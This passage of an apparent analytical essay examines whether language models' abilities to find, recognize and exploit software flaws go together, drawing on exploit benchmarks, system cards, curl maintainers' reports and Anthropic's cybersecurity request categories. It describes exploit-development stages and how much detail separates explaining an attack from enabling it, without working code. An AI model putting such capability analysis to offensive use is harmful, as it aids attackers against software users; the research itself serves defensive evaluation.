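If recognition depended heavily on the ability to attack, models that are better at attacking should also be better at investigating attacks. Too few models have been tested on both skills in comparable ways to tell whether this is true. Newer work such as *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which evaluates both offensive and defensive agents, may provide better data.

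Published scores are mixed on whether models that are better at hacking are also better at defensive work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the UK AI Security Institute's hardest set of hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%. Yet Opus 4.7 got further than GPT-5.5 in analyzing fast16. Mythos Preview, however, did well at both kinds of task. It solved 68.6% of the hacking challenges and appears to hold the top score on Microsoft's test of writing detection rules. Sakana AI also reports that its system does well on both CTI-REALM and CyberGym, a test of confirming vulnerabilities in real code.

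The two kinds of test also overlap. The institute's challenges include unpacking disguised malware, which is a defender's job as much as an attacker's.

Even two recognition tests can rank the same models differently. Six models took both ExCyTIn-Bench and CTI-REALM:

| Model | ExCyTIn-Bench | CTI-REALM |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning effort) | 0.582 | 0.495 |
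| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 | 0.587 |
| o3 | 0.456 | 0.471 |
| o4-mini | 0.368 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 | 0.419 |

GPT-5.1 does much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at investigating incidents but much worse at writing detection rules. Chance may explain part of this reversal, since CTI-REALM has only 50 tasks. But if skill at one recognition task predicts skill at another this weakly, a model that ranks high on attack tests and low on a single recognition test is weak evidence that attacking and recognizing attacks are separate abilities.

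## Whether finding flaws and exploiting them go together in language models

The filterer's second premise implies that a model can be good at finding flaws without being good at exploiting them. Because stronger models tend to do better at both, the most informative comparison is between two models of about the same general ability. If one finds as many flaws as the other but exploits far fewer, the two skills do not always go together. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in mid-2026, are the closest thing to such a pair.

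### Four tests of exploit development

Much of the evidence comes from four tests, which differ in how much the model has at the start.

| Test | The model starts with | Lowest success that counts | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A flaw in V8 and the patch that fixes it | Running the patched code | Arbitrary code execution |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Unauthorized code execution | The same |
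| OSS-Fuzz | A program and a place to feed it input | A memory-safety crash | Control of what the program executes next |
| Firefox 147 | A collection of known crashes | Control of a register, a small store inside the processor | Copying a secret file |

Only OSS-Fuzz requires the model to find a flaw.

For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 V8 flaws. They counted a stage as reached if a model managed it in any of three attempts. The table shows five of the models.

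| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside it | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns have a correlation of about 0.92 across all nine models. Part of this is inevitable, because a model generally has to trigger a flaw before it can exploit it. But a model can do well at the first stage and still fail at later ones, as Opus 4.7 did when it triggered 24 flaws and fully exploited none. These results don't measure how well the models find flaws, because the patch points to the faulty lines.

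*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With protective measures off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them, GPT-5.5 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 15. Not all 898 can be exploited; the benchmark's creators estimate that 60–70% allow code execution, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Wang and colleagues turned the protective measures on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and Opus 4.6's to zero.

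The agents often broke in through a flaw other than the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did so in 69 of its 226 break-ins, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. Occasionally it decided that it couldn't exploit the given flaw and looked for others. Writing exploits can therefore involve finding flaws, and a model that is good at writing exploits is likely to be fairly good at finding flaws. The filterer's premise concerns the opposite case, a model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly.

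### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In the system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks". It attributes the model's skill at these tasks to general improvement. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes the lack of deliberate training as a decision to avoid offensive tasks, but Anthropic's wording covers defensive tasks too. The table compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.8, all tested without the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests.

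| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets scoring above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, trials with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |

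Anthropic concludes from the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox results that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but worse at developing exploits. Each test supports a different part of this conclusion.

OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic named after Google's fuzzing project, covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no clues about where a flaw might be, so the test measures the ability to find flaws. However, even the lowest grade requires an input that crashes the program, so a model that read the code and correctly described a flaw but couldn't trigger it would score zero. Since a crashing input is a proof of concept, the test compares an early stage of producing an attack with a late one. It doesn't measure how well either model recognizes flaws that it can't trigger.

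Full exploits were also rare on OSS-Fuzz. If the two models were equally likely to produce one, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about 5% of the time.

The Firefox test gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the model doesn't have to find any flaws itself. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories, and each of the 250 trials starts from one category, but the model can survey all the crashes and choose which to develop. Even partial credit requires control of a register, which is well past finding a flaw. The results of 87.2% and 90.0% are therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good at finding vulnerabilities.

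The Firefox results are better evidence of how often models turn partial success into a full exploit. Mythos 5 did so in 221 of its 225 partly successful trials (98%), Opus 5 in 131 of 218 (60%), and Opus 4.8 in 22 of 172 (13%).

Even this large gap may depend on a few easy bugs. *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, gives that model's results without the two easiest bugs. Mythos Preview made some progress in 85.2% of those trials but produced a full exploit in only 4.4%. If the same was true of the newer models, the gap between them may largely reflect how often each one chose an easy bug and turned it into a full exploit. Choosing the right crash is part of an attacker's skill, but it is narrower than exploit development in general.

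Opus 5 came closer to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. It captured nearly as many capabilities and produced 25% fewer full exploits, compared with 41% fewer on Firefox and 69% fewer on OSS-Fuzz. On ExploitGym, the two models were close when they had two hours for each flaw, but Opus 5 fell behind when they had six, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute gave an early version of Opus 5 access to three simulated networks and told it to attack them, and Anthropic reproduces the results in the system card. On an office network called The Last Ones, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a better-protected network, it got one step further than Mythos 5 in its best attempt but completed fewer steps on average. On an industrial network, it completed more steps than Mythos 5 on average. The institute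 judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once they had access.

These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An intruder can often use such weaknesses without developing a new memory exploit, so a model that is weak at developing exploits may still be good at carrying out attacks. However, on CyScenarioBench, which also tests multi-stage attacks, Mythos 5 solved 47.0% and Opus 5 solved 33.7%, though this result comes from only nine challenges.

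The tests support a narrower version of Anthropic's conclusion. Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at producing crashes in unfamiliar programs but worse at turning crashes into control, though the size of that gap varies greatly between tests. A developer could not rely on such a gap to make a model harmless. Opus 5 still produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench without deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks, compared with two for Opus 4.8.

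### What might explain the gap

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 seem about equally capable overall, so lower general ability is not an obvious explanation. In the later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic scores Opus 5 at 160.73 and Mythos 5 at 159.46 on an index of general capability that combines many benchmarks and is adapted from one by Epoch AI. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely.

The difference in training is one possible cause, but Anthropic would have to compare Opus 5 with an otherwise identical model trained on cybersecurity tasks to isolate its effect. Nobody outside the company can check how close Mythos 5 comes to that, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the size, architecture and training data of Opus 5 as undisclosed. Leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training also differs from filtering cybersecurity material out of the data. Opus 5 may have been pretrained on thousands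 of exploit write-ups without practicing on a vulnerable program, so its results are closer to a test of ability than of knowledge or exposure.

Another possible cause is persistence. In a longer ExploitGym run, Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits after two hours. They also found that Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often dismissed flaws early as unexploitable. A model that stops too soon scores low on exploitation even if it has the skill. If Opus 5 falls behind Mythos 5 only when both have six hours, persistence may explain part of the difference.

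Small differences in reliability can also add up over a long task. Suppose that getting from the first sign of progress to a full exploit takes ten steps and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish about 60% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99.8% of the time will finish 98%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 completed their partly successful Firefox trials at those rates, about 60% and 98% respectively. A long task can therefore produce a large gap between two models even if neither has a special talent for exploits.

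### General coding skill as a common cause

Some evidence suggests that language models improved at finding flaws and at exploiting them at different times. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

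Epoch AI could not find a similar jump in vulnerability discovery, partly because every public benchmark for it was already too easy. It looked at real discoveries instead. The 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview found 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations may simply have been searching harder.

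Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at discovery. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, after other AI tools had examined the code. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. This suggests that recognizing a flaw takes much less capability than Mythos Preview has, although AISLE knew which flaws to test, so the small models might not have found them unaided. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploits, and that its advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgment of severity.

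General coding skill could still be the main reason scores on both finding and exploiting flaws rise from one generation to the next. A model has to follow data through a program to find a missing length check, and to exploit the flaw it also has to work out how the program arranges its memory. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with a crash doubled and full exploits on ExploitBench rose fiftyfold, and Anthropic attributes the newer model's skill to general improvement. On this account, exploiting a flaw takes more of the same skill than finding it, so a model becomes good at finding first.

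Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to explain that way, because it did well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. The UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together in July 2026. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved code execution on the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so on 20 of them on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

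The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the cause may be distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about attacks, so the copied answers would have contained much about programming and little about exploits. If so, an otherwise strong model can be weak at writing exploits because its training material included few of them. But the accusation is unproven, and Opus 5 reached code execution many times without targeted training. Kimi K3 may just be weaker at long, difficult tasks than its general scores suggest. Both of its tests were also offensive, so they don't measure how well it finds or recognizes flaws.

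### Benchmarks that score finding separately

Several benchmarks score the same agents on finding flaws and on other tasks, but the results depend on how finding is defined. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws for which organizations had paid rewards. An agent had to find an unknown flaw, or exploit or repair one it had been told about. To get credit for finding a flaw, it had to submit an exploit that worked on the original program and failed on a repaired version. The best agent did this 12.5% of the time, while success rates for exploiting a known flaw ranged from 32.5% to 67.5%. The low scores for finding don't show that finding is harder than exploiting, because the agent had to do both.

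Zhang and colleagues also ran two models in different agent software. Claude Code and Codex CLI are commercial coding agents with tools for editing files, while the researchers' own agent could only run commands.

| Model and agent | Find | Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, researchers' agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
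| o3, Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3, researchers' agent | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks better at defending than attacking with one agent, but the result reverses with the other. A gap between a model's attack and defense scores may therefore come from its tools. These models are also now far out of date.

EVMbench, which OpenAI and two partners released in February 2026, separates finding from exploiting more clearly. It tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. To get credit for finding a flaw, an agent only has to describe it in a report, which another model compares with the known flaws. The original study found that the best agents detected 45.6% of 120 flaws and exploited 72.2% of a smaller selection.

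Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test with more combinations of models, tools and settings. Opus 4.6 found the most flaws, at 47.5%, but Sonnet 4.6, which found only 29.2%, was slightly better at exploiting them. Across the 15 combinations tested on both tasks, the correlation between the scores works out to about 0.05, practically zero. This probably understates the real connection, because eight of the 15 are two GPT models at different reasoning settings, most combinations had only one run, and the exploitation test contains just 24 flaws.

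Two Gemini models even traded places:

| Model | Flaws found | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 32.0% |

This reversal is hard to explain if exploiting a flaw just takes more of the skill needed to find one, because the more skilled model should then do better on both tests. But the exploit scores differ by only about three points out of 24, so the reversal could be due to chance.

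To rule out memorization, Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, when the models they tested were essentially complete. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. Five models, including Opus 4.6, then had six hours per attempt to carry out a profitable theft in a copy of each system. All 110 attempts failed. The agents often didn't understand how the contract interacted with others, or couldn't assemble the necessary transactions in the right order.

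For these flaws, Opus 4.6 could usually recognize what was wrong but could not complete the attack. This contradicts the strong claim that recognizing a flaw requires the ability to exploit it. The inability may not last. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested in a set of 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Those attacks are old enough that the model may have read about some of them.

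### Finding and repairing flaws without writing an exploit

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tests only defense. The researchers planted flaws of 185 types in real open-source projects to create 250 tasks. Each task describes what the system does and what kind of attacker to expect, but not the type, location or number of the flaws. The agent has an hour to find and repair them. The repair passes if it stops the researchers' exploits and the program still works. The agent doesn't have to submit an exploit, though it may write one to test its repair.

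The best of 11 agents used Claude Opus 5.5 and passed 67% of the time. Agents using Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra came within three percentage points. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the Mythos class, which is separate from Opus, as the company's most capable for cybersecurity. None of the 11 agents used a Mythos model, so the benchmark can't show whether the Anthropic models that are best at attacking are also best at repairing.

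The weaker models did better on CWE-bench than their earlier versions' record on exploits would suggest. GLM 5.3 came last but passed 42% of the time, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 45%. Their predecessors, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, never achieved code execution on ExploitBench. The two benchmarks tested different models, and CWE-bench may be easier, but it seems a model can do a lot of useful repair work well before it can take over a browser engine.

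Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that a working exploit proves the attack succeeded, whereas a repair may stop one exploit and leave other routes open. They reviewed every task by hand to make sure their checks reject incomplete repairs. However, the scoring doesn't penalize unnecessary repairs. An agent that rewrites ten sound pieces of code along with the flawed one will still pass if the program works afterwards, so it can score well without being good at telling flawed code from sound code.

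## Working exploits as proof that a reported flaw is real

Software maintainers have to investigate every report, so reports of imaginary flaws waste their time. Practitioners can therefore argue that recognizing a flaw requires exploiting it to some degree, because a report is only a guess until someone triggers the flaw and produces a visible effect.

### Judging code by reading it

Researchers used to test vulnerability detection by showing a model a single function, a named section of a program, and asking whether it was vulnerable. Models scored well, but *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported serious flaws in the data. Many datasets labeled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, although programmers often alter neighboring code at the same time. In four such datasets, only 25–60% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct.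 In one, 18.9% of the vulnerable test examples also appeared in the training data.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. StarCoder2 had an F1 of 0.68 when they trained and tested it on an older dataset. It scored 0.03 when they tested it on PrimeVul, and training it on PrimeVul instead raised this only to 0.18.

They also tested models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. GPT-4 labeled both functions correctly in 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. It scored below chance because it gave both functions the same label in 79% of pairs, usually "vulnerable". When it gave them different labels, it was right 61% of the time, so it had a slight ability to tell the vulnerable function from the repaired one.

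The question may also have been unfair because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a function's safety often depends on the rest of the program. The photo viewer's copying code is harmless if another function has already checked the length, and nobody could tell that from the copying code alone.

These models are long out of date. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reuses PrimeVul's pairs and also tests models on incomplete code, where general-purpose models still struggled. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the security of code did better than the much larger GPT-oss-120B. But GPT-oss-120B was well behind the best models of 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how well those models can judge code by reading it. Other researchers now ask models to demonstrate a flaw instead of giving a verdict.

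### Running the input on two versions

For the benchmark *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. An agent receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The researchers then run that input on the program before and after the repair. They compile both versions with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop a program and report an error when it misuses memory. Without them, a program might misuse memory and keep running with no visible error.

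For the photo viewer, there are four possible results:

| Unrepaired viewer | Repaired viewer | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error | No error | The file triggers the flaw that the repair removed |
| Error | Error | The file triggers a different flaw, or the repair is incomplete |
| No error | No error | The file demonstrates nothing |
| No error | Error | The repair introduced a new flaw |

Only the first result counts as a success. Like PrimeVul's pairs, the test compares flawed code with repaired code, but nobody has to judge the difference by eye. Some of the agents' inputs failed the test because they also caused errors in repaired programs, and these exposed 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown flaws.

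The best agent in the original study succeeded 22.0% of the time. By October 2026, the best models succeeded more than 85% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws automatically, also rewarded demonstrations. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) explains that a system earned one or two points for a "proof of vulnerability", meaning an input that makes the program crash or otherwise run abnormally. A repair that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned three to six. *ATLANTIS* (2025) gives the formula for each challenge:

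$\text{Score} = AM \times (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)$

VDS is the score for discovering flaws, PRS is for repairing them, SAS is for judging organizer-supplied reports of possible flaws, and BDL is for correctly grouping evidence about the same flaw. AM is an accuracy multiplier, so a system that submitted many wrong answers lost a share of all its points. With a multiplier of 0.8, for example, a two-point proof and a six-point repair would together be worth 6.4 points instead of 8.

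The organizers accepted abnormal behavior as proof without requiring control of the machine, and awarded three times as much for a repair as for a proof. In a newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents must similarly find, trigger and repair flaws in 920 cases.

### What curl's maintainers received

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, have received both very bad and fairly good AI-assisted reports of security flaws. In May 2025 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, threatened to ban anyone who submitted AI-written junk. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the project had yet to see "a single valid security report done with AI help". The project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws on February 1, 2026.

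Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had stopped by April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them were written with AI. About 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. Better tools probably explain much of the change, but the end of the rewards may also have discouraged people who sent junk.

In May curl received a report from Mythos Preview listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers accepted one, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in a post published alongside *curl up 2026 summary*. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Skill at writing exploits would not have prevented those three mistakes, because the maintainers would have rejected even a perfect demonstration of behavior that curl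 had already documented.

Epoch AI nevertheless suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it is good at producing exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. It cites Stenberg and the internet company Cloudflare, who both reported few false positives, though Stenberg's comment about curl refers mainly to about twenty ordinary bugs in the same report. The explanation is plausible, but a stronger model may also just read code more accurately. Separating the two effects would require running the same model with and without the chance to try its exploits.

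More detailed figures come from November 2026, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. They came with reproducers, which are files or scripts that demonstrate the problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
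| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something that needed fixing. Earlier in the year, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl had described ordinary bugs. If another 15–16% described vulnerabilities, roughly 40% described no real problem, compared with 9% of the reports from OSS Scanner.

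This fits the argument that demonstrations weed out imaginary flaws, although the scanner may also have used a stronger model than most people who send reports do. The demonstrations did not make the reports better at identifying vulnerabilities, since only 11% described one, though the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts. A reproducer shows that a program misbehaves, but whether an attacker could gain anything from the misbehavior depends on how people use the program.

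### What Anthropic's public ledger counts

The same distinction helps explain a dispute over Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws in important software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source programs by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, trying to reproduce each one as part of the review, and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real.

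Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so it is more comparable to the 91% of OSS Scanner's reports that identified a real problem in curl than to curl's 11%. The firms also often rated a flaw's severity differently from the models. Anthropic reported that, of an earlier batch of 1,752 findings initially rated high or critical, 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved either rating.

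The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that only 217 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, lists the rest as 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

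VulnCheck thinks the duplicates and withdrawals cast doubt on the 94.2%. A duplicate in the ledger is a bug that Anthropic listed twice. It can still be real, so duplicates are a weak reason for doubt, though counting them twice exaggerates how many flaws the models found. The withdrawals are harder to interpret, since some are retractions and others only replace an entry whose details changed.

The number of fixes is also a poor measure of how many findings are real, because a maintainer may not have had time to repair a real flaw. Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure of 629 repaired flaws for the same date. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software. Still, the count shows that most of the work remains after a model finds a flaw. Anthropic says its main limit is the number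 of people available to check findings, even though its models are among the best at producing exploits.

### What a demonstration cannot settle

A failed attempt to trigger a reported flaw does not show that the code is safe, because whoever tried may not have been skilled enough. Suppose maintainers receive 200 reports of memory errors, 100 of them real, and discard every report that an agent cannot reproduce. If the agent succeeds as often as the best one did on CyberGym in 2025, it will confirm 22 reports, and 78 of the 178 discarded ones (44%) will be real. At a success rate of 85%, 15 of the 115 discarded reports (13%) will be real.

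An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety too. Soon after Mythos Preview found its single vulnerability in curl, the project released fixes for 18, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One had been in the program for 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview examined the code. Before version 8.23.0 came out in the fall, Stenberg announced that it would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one he rated high severity.

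A crash is also weak evidence of how much harm a flaw could do, since models can trigger many flaws that they cannot turn into working attacks. Finding out exactly what an attacker could achieve may require developing the exploit further. But severity also depends on whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, and a maintainer can often work that out without an exploit.

Many flaws, including most logic bugs, never cause a crash. CyberGym covers only memory errors that sanitizers detect. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents most memory errors, would have avoided only 14 of them. A sanitizer that looks for memory errors would probably miss most of the other 67.

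Anthropic's dashboard lists some flaws of this kind, including a chat program that let people bypass its login and an encryption library that accepted forged certificates. A tester can demonstrate the first by getting in without a password. Some weaknesses, however, are not triggered by any input. A website that protects its passwords with MD5 works normally, but the passwords are easier to recover if someone steals the database.

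### How little production is enough

One input that triggers a sanitizer report is enough to confirm a memory error. The argument that a finding without a demonstration is only a guess therefore supports a need only for the ability to produce such an input, which is the lowest stage of producing an exploit, and only for flaws that an input can trigger.

The person who recognizes the flaw also doesn't have to produce the input that triggers it. Curl's maintainers received reproducers with OSS Scanner's reports, and a model that reviews other people's reports could run such files in a sandbox. A model that searches for flaws on its own receives no such files, so it has to get the input from somewhere else.

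A fuzzer can show that a flaw is real without any knowledge of attacks. Google's fuzzing service found all the flaws in CyberGym and produced an input that triggered each one. But fuzzing is slow. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal a flaw in the projects that the service tests, and about five hours for a human expert to reproduce a flaw from a public report. The expert's task is easier because the report describes the flaw, but the difference also suggests that a good description can save a lot of time.

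Sanitizers replace a different skill, noticing memory errors, but they work only when someone supplies an input. Of these methods, only formal proof can show that a flaw is absent, but a failed attempt may mean only that the prover wasn't good enough.

A model with no skill at exploits could combine these tools. It might read the photo viewer's code, notice the missing length check, and write a test with an image file whose listed size is wrong. Programmers often write such tests, which supports Moussouris's argument about testing fixes. If the model couldn't write the test, it could still direct a fuzzer to the suspect function. Researchers could measure how much less effective this is by repeating CyberGym with agents that may direct a fuzzer but not write the inputs themselves.

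## How much detail separates explaining an attack from enabling it

The filterer's third premise is that developers can separate what defenders need to know about flaws from what attackers need to exploit them. A description of a flaw can range from a statement that it exists to a finished attack program. The premise is plausible only if defenders need much less detail than attackers do.

### Seven levels of detail

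The main example in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) is CVE-2024-4340, an old, patched flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that other programs use to read database queries. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue of known flaws. The table describes this flaw at seven levels of detail. The tool in the last row is imaginary.

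| Level | Example | Defensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Versions of sqlparse before 0.5.0 have a vulnerability. | Deciding which computers to update |
| Class | The flaw is uncontrolled recursion, which can crash a program. | Sorting reports, knowing what to look for in code |
| Cause | A function calls itself once for each layer of a nested list until Python stops it with an error. | Reviewing and repairing code |
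| Location | The function is called "flatten". | Repairing code |
| Trigger | A heavily nested list sets off the crash. | Confirming a report, testing a patch, writing a detection rule |
| Working exploit | A short script builds such a list and crashes version 0.4.4. | Sometimes, judging how serious the flaw is |
| Reliable tool | A program finds online services that use old versions and keeps crashing them. | None, unless an analyst has captured such a tool |

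People don't always learn these details in this order. The official one-sentence description of the flaw gives the class and the trigger but hardly any of the cause. A fuzzer can also find a trigger before anyone knows the cause, and a programmer who understands the cause from reading the code may never build an input that triggers the flaw.

An analyst who reads logs needs a description of the traces an attack leaves instead. In this case, the trace might be a service that stops with a recursion error just after an unusual request. The analyst can learn this from a record of somebody else's attack.

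Incident investigators sometimes have to understand the top two levels, because they find an exploit or a tool on a company's server and must explain what it did. Reading that code doesn't require the ability to write it. But detailed write-ups of earlier exploits might help them read it, so a filter that removed those write-ups could make this task harder.

How much more an attacker needs after learning how to trigger a flaw depends on the flaw. The sqlparse flaw allows only a crash, so triggering it is almost the whole attack. In the photo viewer, the crash is only the first step toward control of the machine. A rule that allowed explanations up to and including the trigger would withhold almost nothing about the sqlparse attack but most of the photo viewer attack.

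### Anthropic's four categories

AI companies already have to draw such lines when they decide which requests a model should refuse. Their rules cover what a model does for users rather than what it learns, but anyone who filters training data has to sort similar material.

For Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's intention |
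|---|---|---|
| Benign | Analyzing logs, reverse-engineering malware, repairing known flaws, asking about historical vulnerabilities | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
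| Prohibited | Writing or debugging malware, evading detection, tampering with logs | Block |

The amount of detail is only one consideration. Anthropic prohibits activities that offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. For the high-risk category, it distinguishes legitimate from harmful work by who is doing it and with what authorization.

Requests about the sqlparse flaw are hard to classify as benign or high-risk. A student who asks what triggered the crash is asking about a historical vulnerability, which is benign. But a complete answer amounts to an exploit for any service that still uses an old version, and developing exploits is high-risk.

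Ransomware is a hard case for separating benign requests from prohibited ones. Suppose an analyst reverse-engineering a piece of ransomware finds a mistake in its encryption that would let victims recover their files without paying. The analyst needs to know exactly what the mistake is to write a recovery program. The ransomware's author needs the same information to fix the mistake, and debugging malware is prohibited. Both requests call for the same explanation at the same level of detail, so a developer can only separate them by their purpose.

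Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection. Tong and colleagues generated evasive malware to make their PDF detectors more robust, and Fable 5 would presumably refuse to help a defender do the same.

### Source code and compiled programs

Claude Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it will help any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in binaries (compiled programs). Anthropic reasons that finding bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software, while people who search binaries for flaws are more often attackers without access to the source.

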